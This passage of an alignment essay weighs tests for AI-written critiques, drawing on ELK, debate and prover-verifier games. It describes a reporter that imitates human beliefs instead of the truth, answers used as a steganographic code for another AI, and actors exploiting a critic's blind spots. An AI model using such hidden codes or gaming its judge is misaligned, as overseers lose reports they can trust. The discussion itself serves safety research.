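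Suppose a person gives the wolf rule a prior of 0.1 and the white-pixel rule a prior of 0.0001. The natural logarithms of these priors differ by about 6.9, so the wolf rule scores higher if the two fit the photos equally well. But the prior counts only once, while the fit adds up over every photo. With 1,000 photos, the white-pixel rule would score higher if it fitted better by an average of 0.007 per photo. As in any Bayesian calculation, a person's sense of what is plausible can therefore decide between rules that fit equally well, but a large amount of contrary data will outweigh it.

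The design also discourages private codes, because the instructions can improve the score only by helping a person, or a model that imitates a person, predict the labels. A string like "velm oq oq 7 tarn" would not help. The equivalent for critiques would be to reward a critic for how well people judge the work after reading the critique, and for how believable they find the critique.

Barnes describes the idea as more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and *notes on learning the prior* treats it as an instructive exercise, not a complete plan. Searching long texts is slow, and much of what a network knows may not fit into words. Even for dog breeds, showing someone examples works better than describing each breed. One alternative is to give people a neural network with labels on its parts, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". A false label could fit the data just as well, such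 as "husky" on the part that detects snow. Barnes hopes that people would reject this label after seeing that a white background activates the "husky" detector without ears, tail or coat.

### Answers that must help another AI

Christiano and colleagues consider a case in which people cannot trust what they see. An AI guards a diamond in a vault, and a predictor predicts what the vault's camera will show if the AI follows a given plan. Some plans would let a thief tamper with the camera so that the diamond would still look safe after the theft. To detect such a theft, people train a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

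People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer, and two different reporters would do equally well on those. A direct translator reports what the predictor has worked out about the diamond, while a human simulator reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too clever for people to detect, which is when the answer matters most. A critic could likewise learn to report the flaws that people would find instead of the flaws that exist.

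Imitative generalisation might help people better understand how the vault works, but Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample called ontology mismatch. The description that best predicts the video may not mention diamonds or thieves. People could use it to predict what the camera will show and still be unable to tell whether the diamond is there. Or the description might keep familiar words but change what they mean, which Christiano and colleagues consider just as bad, or worse if nobody notices.

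The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022) describes a category of contest proposals that reward the reporter for being useful to another AI, an idea the 2021 report does not list. These proposals judge answers purely by their usefulness to a machine. A human simulator only repeats what a person would conclude from the video, so its answers should give another AI little extra help in predicting what will happen, while true answers about the diamond should help more.

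The counterexample is steganography, which means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking text. The reporter can help the other AI by using its answers as a code. Suppose it answers 20 unrelated yes-or-no questions that people cannot check, and the true answer to each is "yes" 95% of the time. Truthful answers carry about 6 bits of information in total. If the reporter chooses its answers freely, they can carry 20 bits about whatever would help the other AI most, but many of them would be false even though people could easily read each one.

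*ELK contest submission* proposes penalties for answers that are long, unpredictable or unlike a person's. A penalty for unpredictability would count against the code in this example, because its answers vary much more than the truth does. But limiting length could make the system less capable, and the proposal's defenders accept that such penalties do not solve the general problem, in which the reporter hides information in whatever choices it has left. A critic has similar freedom on any point its reader cannot check.

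The Alignment Research Center also describes a strategy in which another model uses the reporter's internal activations to try to predict how people will behave. If the activations are useful for this, that is a warning that the reporter may be simulating people instead of reporting what the predictor knows. For critiques, this would mean being suspicious of a critic that seems to have too much information about what its readers will accept.

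### Checkability as a middle position

If a critique is judged by whether people can check it, they don't need to understand it fully, but it has to do more than score well. Leike presents the prover-verifier game of Kirchner and colleagues as one way to supervise tasks that lack answers. The model explains what the verdict should be, which makes the verdict easier for someone else to judge.

Training a model to write critiques that people can check discourages the private codes that a reward for usefulness alone can allow. It also doesn't require people to understand everything. For example, a programmer can test whether an input crashes a program without knowing how the critic found that input.

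The training still needs known answers, so Leike suggests using tasks that have reliable ones. It is unclear whether the skill carries over to tasks that don't. The protein critic would also fail the test, even if it were always right. The test works better for objections than for approvals, because approvals give the reader no specific claim to check.

### Does the right test depend on the use?

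When Quanta Magazine asked Mitchell how much the process inside a reasoning model matters, she said it depends. Her example was AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures. Nobody knows exactly which statistical associations it relies on, but they seem to work. For critiques, the answer also depends on which of three uses they serve.

When a critique is a training signal, only another model has to read it. It should be judged by whether the actor improves on problems that the judge has not scored, and keeps improving as training continues. Individual critiques can be false as long as good work receives a higher reward on average. Kenton and colleagues' position is reasonable here, provided that developers have enough problems with known answers to notice when the actor starts to mislead the judge. But they also suggest that models trained by debate could sometimes hold full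 debates after deployment, to catch undesirable behaviour. Someone making a real decision would then be getting advice from a critic that had learned to make false claims whenever they raised its reward.

When a critique is advice to someone making a decision, such as whether to release a program, it should be judged by whether that person decides better with it than with the verdict alone. A model judge's accuracy does not show this, and neither does an average over thousands of cases if the person cannot tell which critiques are wrong. As Fok and Weld argue, whether the person can check the critique matters more here than whether it is faithful.

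When a critique is a record for accountability, someone may consult it months later to learn why a model turned down a loan or rejected a grant proposal. The record has to be readable, its claims have to be open to challenge, and it has to be faithful to what actually produced the decision. After an OpenAI model solved a famous geometry problem in May 2026, Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that anyone could look at the model's chain of thought, but OpenAI had released a summary of it, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. That hardly matters for a proof, because mathematicians can check it themselves, but a loan applicant who received a rewritten summary of the reasons would have much more cause to complain.

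The weakness of choosing a test by how critiques are used is that their uses change. A company may start by using critiques only in training, then show them to customers because they are available, then keep them as evidence that it reviewed its decisions. Developers then have to reassess the critiques each time the use changes, and apply a stricter test when one text serves several purposes.

### A critic that is 99% accurate and writes nonsense

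Suppose a critic gives the right verdict on 99% of problems with known answers, but writes nonsense next to each verdict. Its owner now wants to use it on research plans, where nobody can check its verdicts.

This critic scores almost perfectly on usefulness, but all the evidence comes from other problems. Suppose 100 of 1,000 research plans are flawed, and half of those flaws are of a kind absent from the earlier problems. If the critic remains 99% accurate on everything familiar but misses every unfamiliar flaw, it will still be right about 94% of the time while missing half of the flawed plans. Nobody could observe either figure. Planting flaws in some of the plans would provide a partial check, limited to the kinds of flaws someone thought to plant.

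A test of understanding would reject the critic immediately, which could lead to many more errors. If this critic is right 99% of the time, the only readable one is right 80% of the time, and both are as accurate on research plans as on the earlier problems, rejecting the better critic means 190 more wrong verdicts for every 1,000 plans. Even if people reject the critic's explanation because they can't check it, that isn't a reason to avoid using its verdict alone, based on its good record on other problems.

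The answer also depends on how the critic is used. Using it as the only training signal would be dangerous even if the 99% carried over, because that figure comes from work that nobody had adapted to the critic. If one kind of wrong plan in a hundred gets past the critic, an actor that tries thousands of plans is likely to find that kind, and training will then make it common. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong training will exploit flaws in any fixed source of reward unless something prevents it. The critic also fails as a record for accountability, however accurate it is, because a researcher whose plan it rejects can't dispute a critique they don't understand.

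How useful an unintelligible critique is as advice depends on how common flaws are. If one plan in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and the critic misjudges 1% of sound plans and 1% of flawed ones, only about one in eleven of the plans it flags will be flawed. Someone has to investigate each flagged plan, and the critique doesn't show them where to look. The critic may still be worthwhile, since investigating 11 plans takes far less work than investigating 1,000.

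Christiano and colleagues recommend a similar approach for reporters if powerful AI arrives before anyone has solved the problem. They suggest training several reporters in different ways and treating a plan as suspect if any one of them reports tampering. If five critics each raise false alarms about 1% of sound plans and their mistakes are unrelated, together they would flag nearly 5% of sound plans, so there would be more to investigate. Christiano and colleagues add that the reasoning fails if training rewards any of the reporters for raising alarms. Debate trains critics this way, because it rewards them when the judge rejects the work.
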